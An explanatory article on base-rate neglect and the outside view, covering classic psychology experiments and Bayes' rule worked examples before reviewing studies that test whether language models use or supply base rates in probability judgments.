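# Do language model advisors neglect base rates or help people use them?

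## What base rates and the outside view are

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. If 1% of forty-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer, the base rate for a woman in that group is 1%, and it still matters after she has had a test. When people have information about a particular case, such as a test result, a witness's statement or a description of someone's character, they tend to give the base rate less weight than they should under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect.

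Many people now ask large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, questions of this kind, such as what a test result means, how long a renovation will take, or whether a new restaurant is likely to survive. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains many statistics but also many of the vivid stories that lead people to ignore statistics. Advice from a model could therefore reduce people's neglect of base rates or add to it, and only experiments can settle which. Much of the vocabulary and many of the test problems for those experiments come from older research on people.

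### One positive test, worked twice

The standard example is a screening problem that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage adapted from earlier work on physicians for *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). Of the women who attend screening at age forty, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of the women who do not. If a woman tests positive, how probable is it that she has cancer?

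By Bayes' rule, the answer is the probability of a true positive divided by the probability of any positive at all:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

In odds form, the same rule is new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 0.80 / 0.096, or about 8.3. The odds of cancer are 1 to 99 before the test and 8.3 to 99 after it, or roughly 1 to 12, which is 7.8% again. Someone who neglects the base rate by leaving out the old odds has only the 8.3 to 1, and concludes that the woman has cancer with a probability of 89%. In practice, most people repeat the 80% from the question or give a number near it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a 1982 report in which 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%.

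The calculation becomes much easier with counts. Take 1,000 women:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 (7.8%) have cancer. The split between 10 women with cancer and 990 without already includes the base rate, so nobody has to remember to multiply by it.

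### What people do with base rates

Kahneman and Tversky reported the experiment that made the subject famous in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man who took no interest in politics and liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

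This design lets us check the answers without knowing how informative a description is. The likelihood ratio for Jack's description is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when we compare their odds. The second group's odds should be (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44, times the first group's. If the first group says 50%, the second should say about 84%. The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%.

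Two further conditions show that even a useless description led people to ignore a base rate they could otherwise use. When asked about a man drawn at random, with no description, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. The same people also read about Dick, whose description Kahneman and Tversky had written to be uninformative (thirty, married, able, well liked by colleagues), and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

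Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type. In a companion study, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of a student named Tom W., which described him as orderly, dull and fond of science fiction, and ranked the fields he was likely to be in. Their rankings correlated at .97 with another group's ratings of how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each field. More than 95% of them thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although people estimated that humanities and education students outnumbered computer science students about three to one. They also distrusted the personality tests behind the sketch, which they expected to pick out the right field only 23% of the time.

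Resemblance cannot fully explain neglect, because people also neglect base rates when there is no type to resemble. In the cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness to a night-time accident says that the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness names the colour correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was Green and the witness named it correctly is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The probability that it was Blue and the witness called it Green is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The chance that the cab was Green is therefore 0.12 / 0.29, or 41%. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, found a median answer of 80%, which matches the witness's accuracy and ignores the base rate. Only about 10% of her subjects came near 41%. She thought people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant to the particular cab, and she found that they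 do use base rates they can interpret as a cause of the outcome.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage objected that such experiments test people on an awkward notation. They argued that percentages are a recent invention, whereas people have always learned from the cases they encounter, so people should do better with natural frequencies, which are counts like those in the table above. They gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems in different formats, and accepted an answer as Bayesian only if both the number and the written working were right. The share of answers that passed rose from 16% with probabilities to 46% with natural frequencies. In a second, smaller study, rewording the probabilities as percentages of a population made no difference. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) gave physicians the screening problem, the share who came close to the right answer rose from 8% with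 probabilities to 46% with natural frequencies.

Later work also finds that natural frequencies improve accuracy, but by less than first reported, and most people still answer wrongly. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites meta-analytic estimates of about 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Three studies in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* used natural frequencies throughout, and accuracy was only 14% to 17%.

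People can also get the answer wrong without neglecting the base rate. The most common mistake among the Salzburg students was to give the share of people who have both the condition and the positive sign (0.8% in the screening example), which uses the base rate but leaves out the false alarms. Someone who answers 80% may have ignored the prevalence, or may have confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes these two errors as intertwined. It is often impossible to tell from the final number alone which error someone made, which is a reason for care when interpreting a language model's wrong answer to such a problem.

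Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, went further and argued that psychologists had "oversold" the whole finding. He concluded from the literature that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when the figures are reliable or learned from experience. The experiment with lawyers and engineers partly supports him, because the gap between 50% and 55% was statistically significant, but that gap was also some 30 points smaller than Bayes' rule requires. One published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), accepted most of Koehler's critique but defended the laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. The claim that people neglect base rates therefore holds up fairly well if "neglect" means giving them too little weight, but not if it means giving them none.

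People also neglect a base rate less when they are told it than when they estimate it themselves. In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) asked people to estimate the mix of red and blue chips in a bag, showed them five chips, and asked again. Most people almost completely disregarded their first estimate. In two further experiments, the researchers told people the likely mix, and neglect shrank but did not vanish. The last experiment used the same mix that people in the first had assumed on average, so the improvement came from stating the mix and not from the mix itself.

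### The inside view and the outside view

In most of these problems the experimenter supplies the base rate, but someone planning a project has to think to look for one, and usually doesn't. The best-known example is a story Daniel Kahneman told about himself, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells. Kahneman was on a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how many months they thought the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30.

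Then someone asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He answered with some discomfort that about 40% had never finished. He could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When asked whether the present team was better than those, he said it was slightly below average, if anything. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

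The written estimates came from the inside view, which means predicting from the details and plan of the particular case. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out. The gap between 30 months and seven years is an example of the planning fallacy, which is predicting that one's own project will take less time or money than similar projects have taken. The expert had known the base rate from other teams all along, but he didn't use it in his estimate until a colleague asked for it.

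A simple experiment that Flyvbjerg reports is further evidence for the same conclusion, as are cost records for railways, roads and bridges. New college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers, which cannot be true of the average student. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores. Although both groups already knew these scores, the second group's average prediction was 20% lower, which was still too high.

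Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, advocates a set procedure for taking the outside view, under the name reference class forecasting. The reference class is the set of past cases chosen as similar enough to supply the base rate. The procedure has three steps:

1. Identify a reference class of similar past projects.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible data on enough projects.
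3. Compare the present project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For the curriculum team, the reference class was earlier teams at the same stage, of which 40% never finished and the rest took seven to ten years. A slightly below-average team should expect a result near the middle of that distribution or a little worse. The spread matters as well as the average, and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, includes it in the definition of the outside view. He gives the example of a student who wants to know how long a thesis will take, and who would do better to ask 10 or 15 of last year's students than to study the outline.

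A forecaster who takes the outside view can still use the details of the case. In Bayes' rule, the reference class gives the prior odds, and the details of the project are evidence that may shift them. Kahneman and Tversky argued that the less accurately a kind of evidence predicts outcomes, the closer the forecast should stay to the base rate. A plan and a feeling of confidence are weak evidence, since most of the teams that failed presumably had both.

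### Choosing the reference class

Most of the difficulty lies in the first step, because every case belongs to many classes with different base rates. The woman in the screening example can be grouped by her age, which is forty, but also by her family history, country or medical record. If the prevalence in a narrower group she belongs to is 5% instead of 1%, the same positive result means she has about a 30% chance of having the disease instead of 7.8%. Both calculations are correct, and Bayes' rule does not determine which group to start from.

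Flyvbjerg says the class must be broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable. These demands conflict. If a planner narrows the class to ten very similar projects and finds that four failed, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 12% to 74%. A thousand loosely similar projects would give an estimate precise to within a few percentage points, but that rate might not apply to the planner's project. Another reply to Koehler, *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), faulted him for paying too little attention to how the precision of a base rate interacts with information about the reference class.

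Some cases have hardly any precedents, and Flyvbjerg concedes that new and unfamiliar technologies are hard to place in a reference class. He also concedes that a forecast from past cases may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record. Even where precedents exist, the figures may be inaccurate. Kahneman's expert was working from memory, and people may more easily remember teams that dragged on than teams that finished quietly. Koehler complained that laboratory research had overlooked how ambiguous, unreliable and unstable real-world base rates are. Planners can also deceive themselves, since a planner who dislikes one reference class can nearly always find a reason to prefer another.

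### Scoring a forecast

The screening and cab problems have a right answer that anyone can calculate. A forecast about a real project or election has none, only an outcome, and one outcome says little about whether 70% was a sensible figure. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, most often with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For two forecasts:

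- 80% for an event that happens: (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04
- 30% for an event that does not: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

The Brier score is the average, 0.065. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The base rate is a harder benchmark to beat. If a certain kind of event happens 10% of the time, a forecaster who always says 10% will score about 0.09 without examining any individual case. A score of 0.09 on such questions is therefore no evidence of skill, and anyone who scores higher than that would have done better by using the base rate alone.

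### Five places where advice can fail

An advisor, human or machine, can go wrong with base rates at five points. It may ignore a base rate given in the question, as most people do in the cab problem. If the question doesn't give one, the advisor has to recognize that past cases are relevant, choose a reference class and get its rate roughly right. It must then weigh the base rate against the case, and it can give too much weight to either. After a positive test, for example, staying at 1% and jumping to 80% are both mistakes.

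The remaining two points concern the user. First, users often have their own view and may insist that their team is exceptional. If they give a reason, the advisor should adjust its estimate by as much as the reason justifies, but if it adjusts merely because they insist, it is disregarding the base rate it found. Second, the user has to use the advice. Kahneman's team got a good outside view from its own expert in time to act on it, but went on with the curriculum anyway.

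## Whether models use a base rate that is stated in the question

The simplest test of an advisor is to give it the base rate and check whether its answer reflects that rate. Researchers who test language models this way mostly borrow their method from the psychology experiments. They write a vignette, a short story with numbers, that has a normative answer (the one the laws of probability require) and a tempting wrong one. In the cab problem, for example, the normative answer is 41% and the tempting one is 80%.

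The researchers then send the vignette to the model, often many times because its answers can vary, and count how often each answer comes back. If the problem supplies every number, as the cab problem does, each answer can be judged on its own. If the evidence is a description of someone's character, as with the lawyers and engineers, the researchers have to ask the question with two different base rates and see how much the answer changes. With multiple-choice questions, a model can also pick the right option for a bad reason.

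### Trap questions for the models of 2023 and 2024

The early results disagreed. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) reported that human-like reasoning errors had emerged in language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?* They assembled REHEAT, a set of 202 questions on six errors that people make when they judge by resemblance, including base-rate neglect. They took 49 questions from earlier research and adapted the other 153, changing the situation but testing for the same error. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 31.2% of the questions correctly, its predecessor GPT-3.5 34.7%, Meta's LLaMA 2 27.2% and Google's PaLM 2 14.8%.

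The Linda of the title comes from another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The models answered well when Wang and colleagues left out the story and asked only whether B is more probable than A and B together. They failed to apply the same rule to Linda. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score only to 35.1%, although a hint reminding the models to use their statistical knowledge did help.

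These scores probably understate how well the models handled base rates, because most of the models had particular trouble with conjunction questions and the related disjunction questions. The logic of those questions is implicit in the meaning of the words, whereas a base-rate question usually states outright that one group is far larger than another.

The same caution applies to BRU, a second set of questions, from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Of its 205 multiple-choice questions, 40 test for base rate neglect and the rest test for seven other errors, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. Over the whole set, GPT-4 answered 66.8% of the questions wrongly, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro 55.6% and Meta's Llama 3 70B 77.6%.

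Zhong and colleagues then asked GPT-4 in the prompt to define "cognitive bias" and look for instances of it in the decision, and its error rate fell from 66.8% to 31.7%. When they named the particular error that the question was likely to produce, such as the base-rate fallacy, it fell to 21.0%. Gemini improved about as much, while Llama still got half the questions wrong. Like the hint in REHEAT, this suggests that the models of the time could often apply the right rule when the prompt pointed them to it.

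It is much less clear that the method would help someone who wants advice, because a user who could name the error in advance would hardly need the warning. Every question in the set also contains a trap, so a warning may work by steering the model away from the obvious option. Ruling that out would require questions whose obvious answer is correct. Zhong and colleagues tried a more realistic version, in which a newer model, GPT-4o, first had to identify the trap. It named the exact error in 65% of the questions, and a synonym or a broader category in another 15%.

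The lowest reported error rate, 3.9%, came from GPT-4 when the prompt named the error and let the model decline to answer. Of the questions it answered, GPT-4 got 93.5% right and 6.5% wrong. The 3.9% therefore makes sense only as a share of all 205 questions, which means that GPT-4 must have declined about 40% of them.

### The lawyers and engineers again

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report a result for base-rate neglect alone in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They put sixteen classic questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, released between 2022 and 2024, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. To test base-rate neglect, they used the lawyers and engineers problem. Each model read the description of Jack and gave the probability that he was an engineer, once for the group with 70 engineers and once for the group with 30.

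Bini and colleagues classified each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or other. They also grouped the sixteen questions into ten about beliefs, including this one, and six about preferences, such as choices between gambles. The table gives the results for the largest model from each company.

| Model | Rational answers to the base-rate question | Belief questions with mostly rational answers | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers |
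|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 8 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 8 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 10 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 5 of 10 | 3 of 6 |

Three of the four models used the base rate every time. The fourth, Claude 3 Opus, never used it correctly, but only 10% of its answers repeated the human mistake. The other 90% were wrong in some different way, perhaps because the two probabilities differed by too little or too much.

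Bini and colleagues give no numerical rule for what counted as rational on this question, so it is unclear how impressive the 100% is. The odds in the two versions should again differ by a factor of 5.44, so a model that answers 90% when there are 70 engineers should answer about 62% when there are 30. An answer of 80% would move in the right direction but give the base rate too little weight, and a scoring rule that accepted any clear drop would still count it as rational.

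The models also had an easier task than Kahneman and Tversky's subjects in one respect, because their prompt included both mixes of lawyers and engineers, while each subject saw only one. Two questions that are identical except for the base rate make it fairly obvious that the base rate matters. But the answer template made the task harder by putting the probability before the explanation, so the models had to give a number before writing out any working. A model that works through the problem before answering, as many newer ones do, might do better than these results suggest.

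### More rational beliefs, more human preferences

Bini and colleagues mainly found that newer and larger models answered belief questions more rationally but preference questions less rationally. On the belief questions, the four large models in the table were 41 percentage points more likely to give a rational answer than older models from the same companies, and 24 points more likely than smaller models of their own generation. On the preference questions, they were 23 points less likely to do so than the older models and 33 points less likely than the smaller ones.

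One of the preference questions shows what "less rational" means here. Someone who has just received $1,000 can take another $500 for certain or toss a coin for another $1,000. Most people take the $500. Someone who has just received $2,000 must either give back $500 for certain or toss a coin to decide whether to give back $1,000. Most people choose the coin, even though the possible final amounts are the same in both cases. In all 100 runs, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same two choices as most people.

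Bini and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Training models on people's ratings of their answers may pull the models towards human preferences. Larger models learn from more data with more computing power, which may help them pick out statistical facts. This combination matters for advice because a recommendation usually depends on a probability and a preference. A model could correctly use the base rate to estimate the chance that a restaurant fails, then recommend a choice that reflects the common human dislike of a sure loss.

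### Prompts that are meant to correct the error

If a model neglects base rates, the easiest remedy would be a better prompt. Naming the exact error produced the large gains on BRU, but more general instructions have done far less. Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, a method that weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. Averaged over all twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 on the belief questions, though the second gain was only marginally significant. Telling the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors made no measurable difference to their beliefs.

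Bini and colleagues also tried two longer prompts, but only on three questions about gambles, so the results aren't direct evidence about base rates. One prompt gave four steps for calculating expected utility and had no reliable effect. The other summarized Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people misjudge gambles and told the models to avoid those mistakes. It made rational answers 29 percentage points less likely than the single sentence about rational investors did. The models may have copied the errors described, although the researchers think the extra information overloaded them.

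Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that a general warning can also make models less accurate. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on several families of biases. One family, Judgment, draws on an existing set of 30,000 questions about 30 biases, including base-rate neglect. Telling the models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts lowered accuracy in this family by 4.4%. The effect varied widely between biases. For example, the warning helped with questions about how a choice is worded but greatly reduced accuracy on choices between money now and money later. The 4.4% is therefore a poor guide to how such a warning affects base-rate neglect.

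A more serious problem is what the benchmark counts as a bias. One of its example questions asks how likely a company's new line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed. A second version adds that a competitor recently launched a similar line and did well. If the model's answers to the two versions differ by more than ten percentage points, Huang and colleagues score it as biased. But the competitor's success is evidence, though weak because it is only one case. A large jump would be a mistake, but someone who knew nothing else about such launches would be right to raise the estimate somewhat.

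In later experiments, Huang and colleagues compared two instructions for the Judgment questions. The "biased" one stated that similar past situations are often a reliable guide to future performance, and the "debiasing" one stated that they are not. Taking the outside view means relying on similar past situations, so the debiasing instruction explicitly conflicts with it. A model that followed that instruction strictly could score as less biased and give worse advice about base rates.

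The researchers compared the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer) under these two instructions, then subtracted the difference while the model was working. This cut biased answers to the Judgment questions by about 28%, but subtracting a random pattern did nearly as well. Across the bias families, subtracting the measured difference beat the controls by only 1.6%. The subtraction strength that worked best on Judgment questions also lowered Qwen's scores on tests of general ability by 19 percentage points.

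### Textbook problems in the training data

The Jack and Linda problems have appeared in articles, textbooks and popular books for decades, usually with the correct answer and an explanation of why people get it wrong. Language models learn from such text, so a model may reproduce the published answer without working it out, which researchers call contamination. This matters a great deal for advice, because a user's own question will not have a published answer to reproduce.

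Contamination could explain why beliefs and preferences diverged. Texts about belief problems normally include the correct answer, while texts about preference problems mostly report what people chose. A model trained on this literature would seem rational on belief questions and human on preference questions, and a larger model trained on more text would show the pattern more strongly. Bini and colleagues do not test this explanation against their own conjectures.

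One way to check for contamination is to reword the problem. GPT-4 answered the original Jack and Linda questions correctly in all 100 runs of each. It got only about a third of the questions right in REHEAT, where three-quarters of the items are adaptations, and in BRU, which a psychologist developed for the purpose. We would expect this gap if GPT-4 had partly memorized the classic problems. But the comparison is loose, because the three groups of researchers used different question formats and probably different versions of GPT-4, and the two low scores include many errors besides base-rate neglect. A clean test would give the same model the original problem and several disguised versions of it, with the same format and scoring.

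Bini and colleagues used some computer-generated problems, which avoid this difficulty. They simulated random series in which each value equals a fixed fraction of the previous value plus random noise. If the fraction is 0.2 and the long-run average is zero, the best forecast after a value of 50 is 0.2 × 50 = 10, because the series mostly falls back towards its average. Someone who acts as if the fraction were 0.6 will forecast 30. This mistake closely resembles base-rate neglect. The long-run average corresponds to the base rate and the latest value to the striking case, and the forecaster gives too much weight to the latest value.

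The models forecast the next values in 600 series, each from a graph of 40 past values. The series had fractions from 0 to 1. In one-step-ahead forecasts, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true fraction. Smaller models from the same companies gave too much weight to the latest value, as people do in the same experiment. Since no textbook contains these series, the large models must have done more than repeat memorized answers.

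When forecasting five steps ahead, however, the large models also gave too much weight to the latest value. They did so even one step ahead when the prompt explained what kind of process had produced the series. Giving people this explanation does not change their forecasts.

### GPT-5 and the rules of probability

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They examined whether the model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they fit together as the laws of probability require, but did not test base-rate neglect.

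The human answers came from an experiment shortly before the 2020 American presidential election, in which each participant estimated 78 probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states and combinations of states. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same questions 553 times. Each time, they told it to answer as a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one of the participants, and as if the election result were not yet known. They let it see only its seven most recent answers, to roughly imitate human memory.

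They checked three rules. First, the chances that Biden and Trump win a given state should add up to 100%, as should the chances of the four possible results in a pair of states. Second, the chance that two things both happen cannot exceed the chance of either one. Third, the chance that at least one of two things happens cannot be lower than the chance of either one. Breaking this third rule is called the disjunction fallacy.

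| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 100%, two candidates in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average distance from 100%, four results in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |
| Judgments with a conjunction fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Judgments with a disjunction fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5 was far more coherent than people, and its remaining errors were milder. Rating a combination even one point more probable than at least one of its parts counted as a conjunction error. People rated the combination as more probable than both of its parts in more than a third of their conjunction errors, while GPT-5 did so in only 0.5% of its own.

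GPT-5's conjunction and disjunction errors had a correlation of .97 across the 553 runs, whereas in people the two were unrelated. Imannezhad and colleagues relate this to a theory that models human judgment with the mathematics of quantum probability, but they warn that it may only reflect how few errors there were. A simpler possible explanation is that the model's probabilities for opposite outcomes always add up to 100%, in which case every conjunction error comes with a matching disjunction error. For example, "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" is false exactly when Biden wins both, so if such a model rates "Biden wins both" above "Biden wins Ohio", it must also rate "Trump wins Ohio or Missouri" below "Trump wins Ohio".

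Training data contamination is a smaller concern here than with the Jack and Linda problems. GPT-5's training data presumably included the 2020 results, so Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the test 100 times with the 2028 election and unnamed candidates. The error rates fell further, to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions, so knowledge of the outcome cannot explain why GPT-5 did so well.

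### Coherent answers can still be wrong

Coherence of this kind is useful to anyone who asks a model for probabilities, but it is weak evidence that the model uses base rates. Someone who neglects the base rate in the screening problem may say that a woman with a positive test has an 80% chance of cancer and a 20% chance of being healthy. Those figures add up to 100% and break none of the three rules that Imannezhad and colleagues checked.

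We can see the mistake only by comparing the 80% with the prevalence and the test's accuracy. A fair evaluation of base-rate use therefore needs conditional probabilities (the chance of one thing given another). The election questions included some, such as Biden's chance of winning Michigan if Trump wins Missouri, but the published analysis does not score them. Imannezhad and colleagues leave conditional inference and belief updating to future work.

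Even a model that followed Bayes' rule perfectly could be wrong about the world. On average, GPT-5 put Trump's chance of winning Georgia about 10 points above Biden's, or roughly 55% to 45%, but Biden won. A single result isn't enough to show that 55% was a bad estimate. But 45% to 55% would have been just as coherent, and we couldn't tell from a coherence check which estimate was better.

The same is true of base rates. If a model assumes that the prevalence of breast cancer among women at screening is 10% instead of 1%, Bayes' rule with the same test as before gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.0864), or 48%, as the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The arithmetic is correct, but the wrong base rate makes the answer about six times too high. The textbook problem states the 1% prevalence, but patients who type a test result into a chatbot usually don't.

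## Whether models can supply a base rate that is not stated

Someone who is always tired might tell a chatbot that she is 45, doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 29, and ask how likely she is to have diabetes. She gives no base rate, so the model has to supply one. It can recall a figure from its training or look one up. Either way, it has to choose a reference class, such as all adults, women of 45, or women of 45 who are overweight.

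### Recalling population rates

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, use the diabetes question to explain why they tested how well models know the American population. They wrote 169 tasks based on ten public sources, including the census bureau's household survey, health surveys and arrest records. One task covers the share of people of each age who have ever used marijuana. In 75 tasks the rate depends on a single characteristic, such as age, and in the other 94 it depends on two to five together.

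The models were questioned in two ways. One was to ask whether a person aged 16, say, had ever used marijuana, and read off the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. The other was to ask for the probability directly, in bands of five percentage points. A score of 100 meant the model's figures were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, and 0 meant they were no better than an uninformed guess. On the harder tasks, an error of a few percentage points on an uncommon outcome lowers the score sharply. If 10% of every group has a condition, always answering 0% counts as an uninformed guess, so a model that always says 15% scores about 50 and one that always says 20% scores 0.

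When asked directly, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) averaged 41 on the simpler tasks and 33 on the harder ones, compared with 22 and 17 under the first method. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on 63 of the harder tasks. But giving the national average for every group would have scored 46 on those tasks, and Plečko and colleagues say that all the models would score close to zero if that were the baseline. The models therefore showed little useful knowledge of how rates differ between groups. On this evidence, the woman in the example might do about as well using the overall rate of diabetes as using a model's estimate for women like her.

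### Recalling a rate when there is a person to describe

A model may give a sensible base rate when asked for it but not use it when the question describes a person. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) reports three experiments from the summer of 2024, each giving the models less information than the last.

The first experiment used 16 problems that included all the information needed to solve them. One retold the cab problem as an attack at night, with tall and short attackers instead of Green and Blue cabs. The five strongest models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, gave its correct answer, about 41%, in 96% of runs. But the numbers were the same as in the cab problem, so the models could have reproduced a familiar answer.

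The same models scored only 39% on a version with a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and says that the attacker was shorter. But the answer key for this version appears to be wrong. It accepts only answers near 41%, which is the probability without the second witness's testimony. If the witnesses err independently, Bayes' rule gives 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.119), or 23%.

The second experiment resembled the lawyers and engineers problem. The models were told that psychologists had described 100 professors, of whom either 75 or 25 were computer scientists and the rest taught humanities. Given the same description, the odds that a professor is a computer scientist should be nine times as high with 75 computer scientists as with 25. When the description was uninformative, four of the six models' odds differed by a factor very close to nine. When it was of a careful man who enjoyed coding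 and mathematical puzzles, GPT-4o answered 78% with 75 computer scientists and 74% with 25, so its odds differed by a factor of only 1.25. The other five models' factors ranged from 1.2 to 2.6.

This seems to conflict with Bini and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 used the base rate in every run. One possible reason is that their prompt included both mixes of lawyers and engineers, while each of Li and Rui's prompts gave only one. The wording also mattered. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o to "compute" the probability instead of to "indicate" it, the answers became 95% and 67%, and the odds differed by a factor of about ten. Li and Rui conclude that models have two modes of judgment, one that follows Bayes' rule and one that follows resemblance, and that small cues in the prompt can determine which one they use.

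In the third experiment, the models had to supply the base rate themselves. They read a description of Adam, a quiet young man who is curious about plants, loves animals and enjoys puzzles. He was a graduate student in the United States in 2021. In separate prompts, Li and Rui asked five models what share of US graduate students that year were in each of three fields, how likely Adam was to be in each field, and how closely he resembled a student in that field.

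| | Share of all graduate students | Probability for Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and veterinary science | 2–5% | 44–76% |
| Business administration | 17–32% | 9–20% |

The probabilities for Adam correlated strongly with the resemblance ratings (.90 to .98, depending on the model), much like the psychology students' rankings for Tom W. The probabilities for Adam had a strong negative correlation with the models' own base rates.

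The sketch is evidence, so a large jump isn't automatically an error. But GPT-4o went from 2% to 44% when asked about agricultural and veterinary science alone, which would be right only if the sketch were almost 40 times as probable for a student in that field as for any other student. The other models' answers imply ratios from about 45 to 155. When Li and Rui asked the models for these likelihoods directly, the ratios were close to 1, which would leave Adam's probability almost unchanged. Ratios that low are also hard to believe, since a love of animals must be more common among future vets than among other students. Still, a short personality sketch can hardly justify a ratio of 40, so the models almost certainly gave the base rate too little weight.

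Li and Rui then reworded the question four times, each time telling GPT-4o more strongly to apply Bayes' rule. Only the last version made it work through the calculation step by step. Its estimates for agricultural and veterinary science fell to between 26% and 42%, but it now started from a base rate of 10% to 30%, whereas it had given 2% to 4% when asked separately. The description seems to have influenced the base rate it recalled. A user who checked the working would find Bayes' rule applied correctly to an inflated base rate.

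Li and Rui suspect that the cause is training on people's choices between pairs of answers, which teaches a model what distinguishes a good answer from a bad one but not how common anything is. They did not test this. Plečko and colleagues compared models before and after training to follow instructions, and found no consistent change in the models' knowledge of population rates.

### Frequency in text and frequency in the world

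Recalled rates may also be wrong because models learn from writing, and people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Plane crashes, for example, get far more coverage than safe landings. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) present a theory that models are very good at learning the patterns in the text they receive but cannot check how that text came about, such as which cases went unreported or how many articles copy the same source. They cite an estimate that only 33% of online news articles are original, and findings that models link "he" to prestigious jobs such as doctor three to six times as readily as "she", which exaggerates the real imbalance.

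Suppose that a complication affects one in 1,000 patients who have a certain operation, and that those patients are 50 times as likely as the others to write about the operation online. The odds of the complication are 1 to 999 among patients but 50 to 999 among the written accounts, so about 5% of the accounts would come from patients who had it. A model that used that share as the base rate would overestimate the risk almost fiftyfold.

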